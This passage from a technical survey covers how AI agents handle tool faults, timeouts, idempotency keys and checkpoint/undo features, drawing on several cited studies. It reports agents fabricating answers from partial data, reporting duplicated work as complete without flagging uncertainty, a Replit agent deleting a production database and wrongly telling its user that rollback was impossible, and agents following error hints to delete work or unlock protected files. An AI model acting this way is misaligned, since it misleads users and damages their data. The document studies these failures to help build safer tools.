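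Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% rate for corrupted values probably has nothing to do with the corruption. If agents would have reported problems just as often without it, the wrong value itself prompted a report in about 44% of the remaining trials (the increase over 26.8%, divided by the 73.2% of trials without a report), compared with 88% for an explicit error. These figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% rate (45.7% to 71.2%) is far below the rate for explicit errors.

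### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

In matched trials, reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than instruct models. The difference was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek difference could easily be chance. The reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but both groups recovered about equally often.

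This may be partly because the judge counted an agent as noticing a problem only if the agent said so. Reasoning models may do more of their checking while deliberating and then act on it without mentioning it, which would fit their more frequent changes of plan. Three pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule, and Kraishan notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran.

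For the Claude pair, Kraishan also added an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both well within chance. With corrupted values, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

This seems to contradict the calculator study, where a warning helped a lot. Kraishan suggests that those models judged a single output on request, while the agents had to spot the anomaly during a task. Also, Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan asked agents to compare the result with their expectations. An agent that expects a list of customers may decide that a list with one customer missing matches its expectations.

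### From wrong values to unwanted changes

In Kraishan's trials, the layer changed only what the agent read, and the simulated service was in exactly the state that a successful call would have produced. A corrupted tool result is therefore not itself a side effect. Most of the side effects described so far are real changes that the tool result omits, although what it does report is true.

The study therefore applies to side effects only by inference. In both situations, the agent gets a normal-looking result and has to notice from its content that something is wrong. A side effect that the tool doesn't report should be harder to detect than a corrupted value, because the result may contain nothing incorrect. A side effect listed in an effect summary could be easier to detect, as with the formatter that deleted documentation.

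Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the service ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for comparing recovery rates. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Trials with corrupted values reached 60.4%, but this measure can miss the harm they cause. If an agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on, the service doesn't change, but the user would still get a wrong answer.

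After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. They rarely repeated a call with the same inputs. Repeating a search only takes extra time, but if a tool creates bookings or sends messages and an earlier attempt had worked, each new attempt could create another booking or send another message.

### Partial data and fabricated answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents tell the user after a fault. Their agents worked with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Three of the nine kinds of fault could come from these systems themselves, when the operating system refused to open a file or the web server returned an error or demanded a login. The researchers injected the other six, imitating what a real program would return, such as SQLite's message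 that a database is locked.

Four models attempted 30 tasks with various faults, for a total of 2,100 runs. Another model compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that it couldn't get the data.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
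| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Many of the answers called "fabricated" were calculated from incomplete data rather than invented. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. In terms of the five states, the tool had done part of the job and returned a result that looked complete.

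This kind of fault led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, more than any other kind. That is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred, there was nothing to cut, so it had no effect. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

The researchers kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the tool returned. The agent fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. The researchers did not test partial data with an honest label, such as "500 of 1,000 rows returned". Testing this would be useful because the agent could keep the data and know that some was missing.

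Kaynar and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced fabrication. When the same models acted without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, since switching off a model's reasoning is different from comparing two separately trained models. An instruction to report missing data and never make up values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. With partial data, however, the rate went from 38% to 40%, since the instruction can't help an agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete.

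### A second model as monitor

The researchers also tested a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) combined with some ordinary code. It worked in two stages:

1. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent advice, for instance to stop repeating a call that would never work.
2. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool result and recalculated simple sums, averages and counts. In the remaining cases, a language model checked that the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

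With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come just from getting advice from a stronger model. Claude Haiku was the only agent whose accuracy fell. Its share of correct answers dropped by 5.7 percentage points, though its fabrication rate also dropped, by 6.9 points.

An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no better information than the agent, whereas code can at least determine whether a number appears in a tool result.

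The monitor was weakest against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because it started only after an error and there was none. The code couldn't help much either, because if an agent correctly adds up incomplete rows, recalculating from the same rows gives the same wrong total. A monitor that reads only the agent's tool results can't supply data the tool left out, so the best place to fix this is the tool itself.

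### Errors that list the alternatives

A reported failure is useful only if the agent can work out what to do next. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied the error messages in 50 small text-based games. The model had four attempts to write a plan of up to four commands, and the game either accepted each plan or returned an error.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The basic error message reported only that this command was "not admissible". A fuller version named the rejected command and its position in the plan. The most complete version also listed up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point, including one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

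| Error message | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| With position and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| With alternatives too, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| With alternatives too, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Almost all the improvement came from listing the alternatives. Putting the information in labelled fields instead of prose made no clear difference to the number of wins, although the models needed slightly fewer attempts. Extra attempts didn't make up for the basic message. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with that message whether it had four attempts or eight.

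Both models are small, and listing every valid command is easy in a game, but many real tools could offer something similar. An error for the misspelt folder `scr` could list the folders that exist, and one for a rejected payment plan could name the valid plans. Ray and Goyal also ran a coding test in which Qwen's first answers all passed the one visible check. One of those answers was wrong, but because it passed, it produced no error message to improve.

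When an agent can change files and records, the alternatives that an error message suggests also affect safety. If a user tries to delete a Git branch with unmerged work, Git refuses and prints the command that deletes it anyway. This is convenient for a person who is sure, but an agent that has learned to follow such suggestions may delete the work without asking.

The experiment by Kaynar and colleagues contains a milder example. In runs where a file's permissions blocked access, the agents normally couldn't change those permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 81.9% of these runs instead of 9.7%. The researchers rightly counted this as recovery in a test environment. On a company's server, however, someone may have locked the file deliberately, and unlocking it would be a side effect prompted by the error message.

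## Timeouts and writes whose outcome is unknown

A timeout is an explicit error, but it shows only that no reply arrived in time, not whether the action failed. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer $80 and gets a timeout. The network may have lost the request before it reached the payment company, or lost the reply after the company took the money, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The agent receives the same text in all three cases. According to *Advanced error handling*, documentation from the large payment company Stripe, getting the connection back doesn't show whether the request succeeded either.

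If the agent sends the charge again, the customer may pay twice, but if it gives up, the customer may not have paid at all. Amazon Web Services' *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until it is confirmed, but harder to perform it exactly once.

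### A sandbox that records every effect

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) of Microsoft measured how often agents get this wrong. Li built Limbo, a sandbox that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents did office work there, such as announcing a release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. Li wrote twelve task templates and filled them in with different products, customers and amounts. Every instruction ended with a request that each action happen exactly once.

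In most episodes, the sandbox disrupted one write in one of twelve ways, which Li calls fault modes. These six matter most here:

| Fault | What the agent receives | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The service did the job, but the reply got lost |
| Late commit | Timeout | The service does the job 90 seconds after the agent sent the request |
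| Misleading server error | Error 500 | The service did the job |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The service did the first half of a batch |
| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the service did the job twice |

Two others are variants. In one, the write commits 40 seconds to two hours late, and in the other, the call returns a 500 error and nothing has happened. The remaining four are clear errors, such as a rate limit, and agents duplicated a write in only 0.4% of those episodes.

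The sandbox records every effect in a ledger that the agent can't see. A program compares the ledger with the task, so the results don't depend on the agent's report or on another model's judgement. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. Agents can wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 minutes.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used one of three production harnesses: GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Hermes Agent.

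### Where a read-back helps and where it doesn't

If a write succeeds but its acknowledgement is lost, the agent can look for the charge or post and find it. The six frontier models, the most capable in the study, usually checked before acting and created a duplicate in only 0.5% of these episodes. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18%. A 500 error after a successful write misled both groups more often, leading to duplicates in 8% of episodes for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker ones.

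The frontier models did far worse when a read-back couldn't reveal the outcome, creating duplicates in 56% of episodes with a late commit and 74% of episodes with redelivery. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a duplicate for each model.

| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
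| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li left it out of the combined figures. Most models have nearly the same rate for redelivery because the agent gets an ordinary success message and has nothing to react to.

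The good results in the first column depend partly on the instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates on faults that a read-back resolves rose from 12% to 22% overall, from 4% to 7% for frontier models, and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones. Most users wouldn't think to add such an instruction.

### Why checking first can't rule out a duplicate

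In the following timeline, an agent publishes a post and checks before trying again. The 90-second delay comes from Li's sandbox, and the other times are invented.

| Time | If the network lost the request | If the request is only delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent publishes a post | The agent publishes a post |
| 30 s | It gets a timeout | It gets a timeout |
| 35 s | It lists the posts and doesn't find its own | It lists the posts and doesn't find its own |
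| 40 s | It publishes the post again | It publishes the post again |
| 90 s | There is one post | The first request goes through, and there are two posts |

At 40 seconds, the agent has seen the same things in both cases, so it can't tell whether to retry or wait. Claude Opus 5.5 took much the same steps with a product announcement on the simulated LinkedIn. It listed the posts before and after its second attempt and then reported the task complete, but the first request still went through at 90 seconds.

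Li proves a general version of this for any strategy that relies only on what the agent can observe, when the write has no protection against repetition. If the network lost the request, the agent can finish the task only by sending it again. Suppose the agent always does this within a time *T* after the timeout, and new records take a time *λ* to show up in a read-back. If the original request instead goes through after a delay *δ* longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees nothing different before it retries, so it creates a duplicate. A strategy that waits longer has a larger *T*, but a long enough delay will still cause a duplicate.

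An agent can avoid this by being willing to leave the task unfinished. In 84 late-commit episodes, the agent never repeated the write, and it avoided a duplicate in 99% of them. GPT-6 Astra asked the operator in at least one such episode, which may partly explain its lower rate.

Waiting also works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li tested harness code that waited for an assumed maximum delay to pass, then checked before retrying. With the fixed 90-second delay and an assumed maximum of two minutes, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, they succeeded in 67% of episodes when the code assumed a maximum of five minutes, and in 84% when it assumed an hour. With the one-hour assumption, the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes.

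When agents chose how long to wait, they didn't wait long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service with a delayed listing, and they counted the delay from the error instead of from when the write went through. On the simulated Weibo, for example, a new post can take three minutes to appear. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits three minutes will check at 210 seconds, but a post that went through at 90 seconds may not appear until 270.

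A check before each retry is still much better than none. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check in code around the tool, along with identifiers for recognising repeated requests. In a task that involved sending a welcome message, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% at the highest fault rate. They tested only one model on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per setting.

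### How an idempotency key makes a retry safe

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. For the $80 charge, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the charge with the key `renewal-481`.
2. It gets a timeout and sends the same charge with the same key.
3. Whichever request the service processes first creates the charge, and the service stores the key with the result.
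4. When the other request arrives, the service recognises the key and returns the stored result without charging the customer again.

The agent doesn't need to find out what happened to the first request. If it was lost, the second one creates the charge, and if it was late, the service ignores it when it arrives. The service also ignores duplicates delivered by the network, because they have the same key. The agent can repeat the request until it gets a reply, and there will be exactly one charge. Adyen's *API idempotency* (2026) documents this guarantee for payments that time out.

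An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if every attempt uses the same key, so AWS advises developers to generate it once and pass it to each attempt. Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ. It may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats another request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes, so an agent that resumes a session after a longer break could charge a customer twice even with the right key. After the window closes, the agent has to find out what happened to the original request before it does anything else.

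The first attempt needs the key too, because a key added to the retry can't identify the original. In Li's late-commit episodes with keys available, agents retried writes with the original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% led to duplicates. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries created duplicates.

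An agent can also retry with the wrong key because of the prompt's wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a timeout, the original key and a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the correct key. A harness could avoid the problem by storing the key itself and attaching it to every repeat of the same request, as Li also recommends.

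### Adding keys to every write

A tool contract is what a tool accepts, guarantees and reports. Few contracts in Li's original sandbox included keys. Billing and only one of the four social platforms accepted them, while email, tickets and deployments did not. Li then added keys to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, documented them in the tool descriptions, and left everything else unchanged.

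Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The table combines four models and gives the percentage of episodes with a duplicate.

| Fault | Original contracts | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading server error | 21 | 6 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 |
| Partial batch | 25 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 |

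Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, got a similar result on different tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Li had also tested, and GLM-5.2. They took workflows that an agent could normally complete and dropped the acknowledgement of one write. When the harness sent keys but most services did not use them, agents recovered in 33% of cases. When every service used the keys, agents recovered in 97% of cases and created no duplicates. Sending a key is therefore not enough by itself, and the tool's description needs to state whether the service uses it.

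Keys also don't repair a job that stops halfway. In four UndoBench workflows, a failure left the outside system in an intermediate state, such as a partly set up database table. Agents with a key for each call never recovered. Checking the state before each retry helped in 26% of cases, all from a single workflow. In the others, the check didn't reveal enough or the agent had no suitable way to repair the damage.

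### What a share of explained variance means

Li also calculated how much the AI model, the tool contract and the type of fault each contributed to the differences between episodes. The calculation starts with a prediction based only on the overall rate of duplicates, then adds which model acted in each episode, which fault occurred, and whether the write accepted a key or had a reliable read-back. Each factor's share is how much adding it improves the prediction, averaged over the possible orders of adding the factors.

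| Factor | Faults that a read-back resolves | Faults that it can't resolve | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |

The 53% means that, for faults a read-back resolves, knowing the model helped the prediction more than knowing the contract and the fault combined. It doesn't mean that models caused 53% of the duplicates, or that a better model would prevent 53% of them. The shares divide only the variation that the three factors explain. The prediction's fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.51 for the first group of faults and 0.72 for the second.

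The shares also depend on what Li compared. If all nine models had been equally bad at checking, the model's share would have been zero. In the experiment with production harnesses, which used only frontier models, the model's share for the first group of faults was 39%. Despite the 8%, the choice of model matters for late commits, where frontier models' duplicates ranged from 25% with GPT-6 Astra to 72% with Grok 4.7. The contract has the larger share because frontier models almost never duplicated a write that accepted a key, and the model makes hardly any difference to redelivery.

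Li planned the combined analysis in the last column before the experiment. The split into two groups and the tests of keys on every write, waiting and the shorter instruction were added afterward, so those results are exploratory. The evidence for the effect of changing the contract is still fairly strong, because Li changed only the contract and compared the same tasks and faults. But the 25,930 episodes used simulated services and came from twelve task templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than that many unrelated tasks would. GPT-6 Astra's 25% rate on late commits has a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 42%.

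### When a delayed read-back is worse than none

In Li's sandbox, frontier models created duplicates more often when they could look up the result of a write. Excluding redelivery and writes that accept keys, they did so in 13% of episodes with no lookup, 28% with a lookup that was always up to date, and 31% with one that lagged. Without a lookup, agents asked the operator in 87% of episodes. When they had one, they usually used it and trusted the answer, even if the write was still on its way.

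The 13% comes from a single simulated platform, where the operator always told the truth and answered within 15 minutes. An agent working overnight might get no answer until morning. The comparison is more direct when limited to agents that checked before retrying after a lost acknowledgement. They created duplicates in 13.4% of episodes when the lookup lagged and 0.8% when it didn't.

Tool designers can reduce this risk by stating the lag. When Li removed such statements from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched episodes. Putting the warning in the tool result, where the agent needs it, might help even more. Instead of "0 posts found", a tool could return "0 posts found; posts from the last 3 minutes may be missing".

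Telling an agent that its writes will be checked can also make it less careful. Li tested a guard, a layer of harness code that told the model it would verify any write with an unclear outcome before allowing a retry. When writes committed late, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes with the guard, compared with 12% without it, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check was no better at detecting delayed requests than the model's own.

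### Harnesses and hidden retries

The harness made little difference. With the original contracts, Li found duplicates in 26% of episodes with the minimal harness, 27% with Copilot CLI, 29% with Hermes and 30% with Codex CLI. When Li put keys on every write, GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rate fell from 35–37% to zero in all four harnesses. Sah and colleagues also found nearly identical recovery rates in the two agent frameworks they compared.

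Li restricted the harnesses to the sandbox's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which made them more alike than they would be in ordinary use. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without notifying the model. When Li added this feature to the minimal harness, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The second post or email had already gone out by the time the model received a result, so even a careful model couldn't prevent it. The Ruby library described in Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* also retries automatically, but it sends an idempotency key.

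### Duplicates that agents reported as completed work

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of them. The final report had a field for operations whose outcome was uncertain, but in 80% of the 1,279 episodes the agent reported completion and left that field empty. A user who read such a report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

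Often the agent had no evidence of the duplicate either. Under redelivery it received only a success message, and under a late commit the first write could go through after the agent's last check. But an agent that repeats a write after a timeout knows that the first attempt might still go through. It could tell the user, "The LinkedIn post timed out and I sent it again, so please check for a second copy."

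## Checkpoints and undo in coding tools

Coding tools offer checkpoints, which can restore files that an agent deleted. An idempotency key, which can prevent a second charge, can't do this. A checkpoint can save the files, the conversation or both. It helps only if it includes what the agent changed, and products differ widely in what they save.

### Copying single files or the whole project

Some tools, such as Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, copy only the files they are about to edit. According to Anthropic, the SDK backs up a file just before one of the edit tools changes it, and each user prompt marks a checkpoint. When someone returns to a checkpoint, Claude Code deletes the files that its edit tools have created since then and restores the old contents of the ones they modified. This takes little space, but the harness has to identify each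 file before it changes.

Other tools save the whole project. Google's *Checkpointing* describes how Gemini CLI does this with a hidden Git repository in the user's home directory, which leaves the project's own Git history alone:

1. The agent proposes an edit, and the user approves it.
2. Before making the edit, Gemini CLI saves all the project's files to the hidden repository. It also saves the conversation and the pending tool call.
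3. Gemini CLI makes the edit.
4. If the user later enters `/restore` and picks this checkpoint, the files and the conversation go back to the saved state. Gemini CLI then proposes the same tool call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

Tools also differ in how often they save checkpoints. Claude Code makes one per user prompt, so if the agent makes 50 edits in response to one prompt, the user can't rewind only the last ten. The command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also saves a checkpoint for each tool call within a turn, according to Kiro's *Checkpointing*. Salesforce says its Agentforce coding tool saves checkpoints just as often, including for shell commands.

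Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Kiro's command-line version deletes its hidden repository when the session ends, so a user who notices a missing file the next morning may have no checkpoint to restore it from.

### Coverage by product

GitHub (2025) announced chat checkpoints for Copilot in the code editor VS Code with the July 2025 release, and most competing products now have something similar. The table compares them using documentation from Anthropic, Cursor, Google (*Rewind*), Microsoft (*Review and revert agent changes*) and Kiro (*Checkpoints*). The dates are those of the documentation, and a dash means the documentation doesn't settle the point.

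| Product | When it saves | Undoes shell changes | Covers files outside the project | Shows a diff | Who restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (September 2026) | Each prompt | No | – | In its VS Code extension | User |
| Claude Agent SDK (November 2026) | Each prompt, if switched on | Only in files the edit tools also changed | – | – | Developer's program |
| Cursor (November 2025) | Each prompt that leads to code changes | – | – | – | User |
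| Gemini CLI, `/restore` (August 2026) | Each approved edit, if switched on | Inside the project, if a snapshot came first | No | – | User |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` (undated) | Each prompt | No | – | Number of changed files | User |
| VS Code with Copilot (November 2026) | Each prompt | No | No | Yes | User |
| Kiro editor (November 2025) | Each prompt | No | – | – | User |
| Kiro command line (November 2025) | Each turn and tool call, if switched on | – | No | Yes | User |

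The entry on shell changes for Gemini's `/restore` is an inference. The snapshot contains every project file, so restoring it should also undo what a shell command did afterwards. But an edit triggers the snapshot, so no snapshot contains a file that a shell command creates and deletes between two edits.

A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* confirms that checkpoints work the same way in that newer version. Another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, explains that the restore button doesn't appear for agents running in the cloud because their changes aren't in the user's local folder.

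Codex doesn't fit the table well. A fork that preserves its commit history shows that a change called *feat: git tooling for undo* added "ghost commits", hidden Git snapshots of the project that Codex could later restore. A later change, *chore: un-ship undo*, disabled the `/undo` command, and another removed it from the documentation. Users still have `/diff`, which doesn't undo changes but, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, shows all changes since the last Git commit, including files that Git isn't tracking yet.

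GitHub's September 2026 documentation for Copilot CLI gives two conflicting descriptions of a rewind. It first describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. But a warning on the same page describes a rewind of the entire workspace, which also reverses manual edits and shell commands and deletes all newer files. The warning is probably a leftover, because it also appears in a copy from June 2026, when the tool restored a whole Git commit. A user who believes the wrong description could lose work or count on a rewind to undo changes that it leaves in place.

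Size limits and exclusions leave further gaps. Copilot CLI skips files over 10 MB and saves no file changes for a turn that changes more than 500 files, which is when a user might most need an undo. IBM says snapshots in its coding tool leave out items including `.env` files, databases, logs and anything Git ignores. Leaving out `.env` files avoids extra copies of passwords, but a rewind then couldn't restore the settings overwritten in the install task described earlier.

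### An edit that comes back and a deletion that doesn't

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands. In this invented session, the user asks the agent to update the settings loader and tidy up afterwards:

1. Claude Code creates a checkpoint for the prompt.
2. The agent changes `src/settings.py` with the Edit tool. Claude Code saves the old contents first.
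3. The agent runs `rm notes/migration.md`. No edit tool has touched this file during the session, so Claude Code has no copy of it. The command prints nothing.
4. The user doesn't like the new loader, opens the rewind menu and chooses to restore both code and conversation.
5. `src/settings.py` returns to its old contents. `notes/migration.md` is still missing.

If the user had committed the notes to Git, they could get them back from there. Otherwise they would need a backup.

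The rewind also makes the deletion harder to discover. The `rm` command was part of the conversation that the user removed, so the agent no longer has a record of it. The user asked to go back to the state before the prompt and has no obvious reason to check the `notes` folder. If the agent had run `rm` but made no edits, the menu would not have offered to restore code, which might have made the user suspicious.

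A harness could close this gap by copying the project before each shell command, or by working at the filesystem level, as Zhong and colleagues do with YoloFS. Either approach would catch the deletion, whatever command caused it.

### When undo destroys later work

Restoring a file can have side effects. Suppose the agent edits a report at 10:00, a colleague adds a paragraph at 10:20, and the user rewinds at 10:30. If the tool puts back the 9:59 version, the colleague's paragraph disappears. Kiro's documentation for its editor warns that this can happen, including after running a formatting tool.

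*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compares three ways of restoring a text file. In both scenarios where someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy unconditionally lost that person's work. Restoring only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the conflict for someone to resolve. The files were small and synthetic, but the first result should hold generally, since a whole-file copy can't contain work done after it was saved.

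The same problem affects databases. In another of their tests, dropping a table to undo its creation also erased a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original state would have shown a perfect recovery.

A preview of the undo can reduce this risk. Before the user confirms a rewind, Qoder, another coding tool, shows how many files the rewind will revert and how many lines it will add and remove. A user who expects to undo one small edit but sees that 30 files will be reverted can still cancel.

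### What the agent learns from a checkpoint

A checkpoint makes a change reversible but does not make it visible. In almost every product in the table, only the user can open the list of checkpoints, so checkpoints add nothing to the agent's tool results. VS Code shows diffs to the user rather than the agent, and its list of pending edits omits changes made by terminal commands.

Tools that already use a hidden Git repository could fairly easily show the agent more of what its commands change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that takes a Git snapshot at every step that modifies files. When the user enters `/undo`, OpenDev compares the current files with the snapshot to find which ones to restore. A harness could make the same comparison after each shell command and add the list of changed files to the tool result.

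A rewind can also leave the agent with outdated information. If the user restores the files but keeps the conversation, the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist. Google advises Gemini CLI users that they may have to tell the model about this themselves. A safer design would have the harness add a message such as "the user restored `src/settings.py` to its 10:00 version". If the agent also has a memory that persists between sessions, false conclusions may remain there after the conversation is gone. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes version control for such memories, so that users can roll them back too.

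An agent may also be wrong about whether undo is possible. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and builds apps, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was testing it. Lemkin said publicly that the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. His account doesn't show why the agent got this wrong. It may have had no tool for looking up the available backups and stated a guess as fact.

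Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes checkpoints that include connected databases as well as files and the conversation. The user chooses whether to restore the database during a rollback and can also move forward again to a later checkpoint. For the agent to give accurate advice, a tool would have to report what each checkpoint contains. An invented example:

```
checkpoint 14 (10:32): project files, database
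checkpoint 15 (10:41): project files only
```

With this result, an agent that dropped a table at 10:45 could tell the user that checkpoint 14 includes the database, and that restoring that checkpoint would lose any data added after 10:32. The tool could be read-only, so the agent could look up checkpoints but not restore them.

### AgentRewind lets the agent go back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent itself control over checkpoints. The system saves the project folder and the conversation together at each step. One tool lists earlier points in the session, with a summary of what the agent did and which files changed, and another returns to a chosen point. Before going back, the agent writes a note about what it has learned, and the system adds the note to the restored conversation so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

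To test it, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with five to 12 requirements each. Whenever an agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again until it has failed at the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
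| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why going back to an earlier point can be better than carrying on or starting over. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed test files that it had to leave unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. When it carried on, it created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting over recovered the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 restarts produced a complete solution. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and completed the task with the right setting.

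The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.4. When a rewind restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for continuing without a rewind, presumably because the agent acted on an outdated description of the project. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%. Several products let users rewind only the conversation, and these results suggest that doing so can cause harm if the agent has changed files since the point being restored.

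AgentRewind's advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established benchmark of 89 tasks, where it completed 83.1% compared with 78.7% for carrying on, a difference of about four tasks. MettleBench probably overstates the benefit for everyday work, because the researchers designed it themselves and looked for tasks in which ordinary operations destroy information.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether agents notice side effects on their own. The agent usually learned from the benchmark's feedback that something was wrong, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on such outside checks. If the agent had deleted a file that no requirement mentioned, nothing would have prompted it to go back. AgentRewind does cover shell commands, but only within the project folder, and it leaves out `.env` files and other secrets. It can't reverse network requests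 or changes to outside services.

### Atomix holds back what it can't undo

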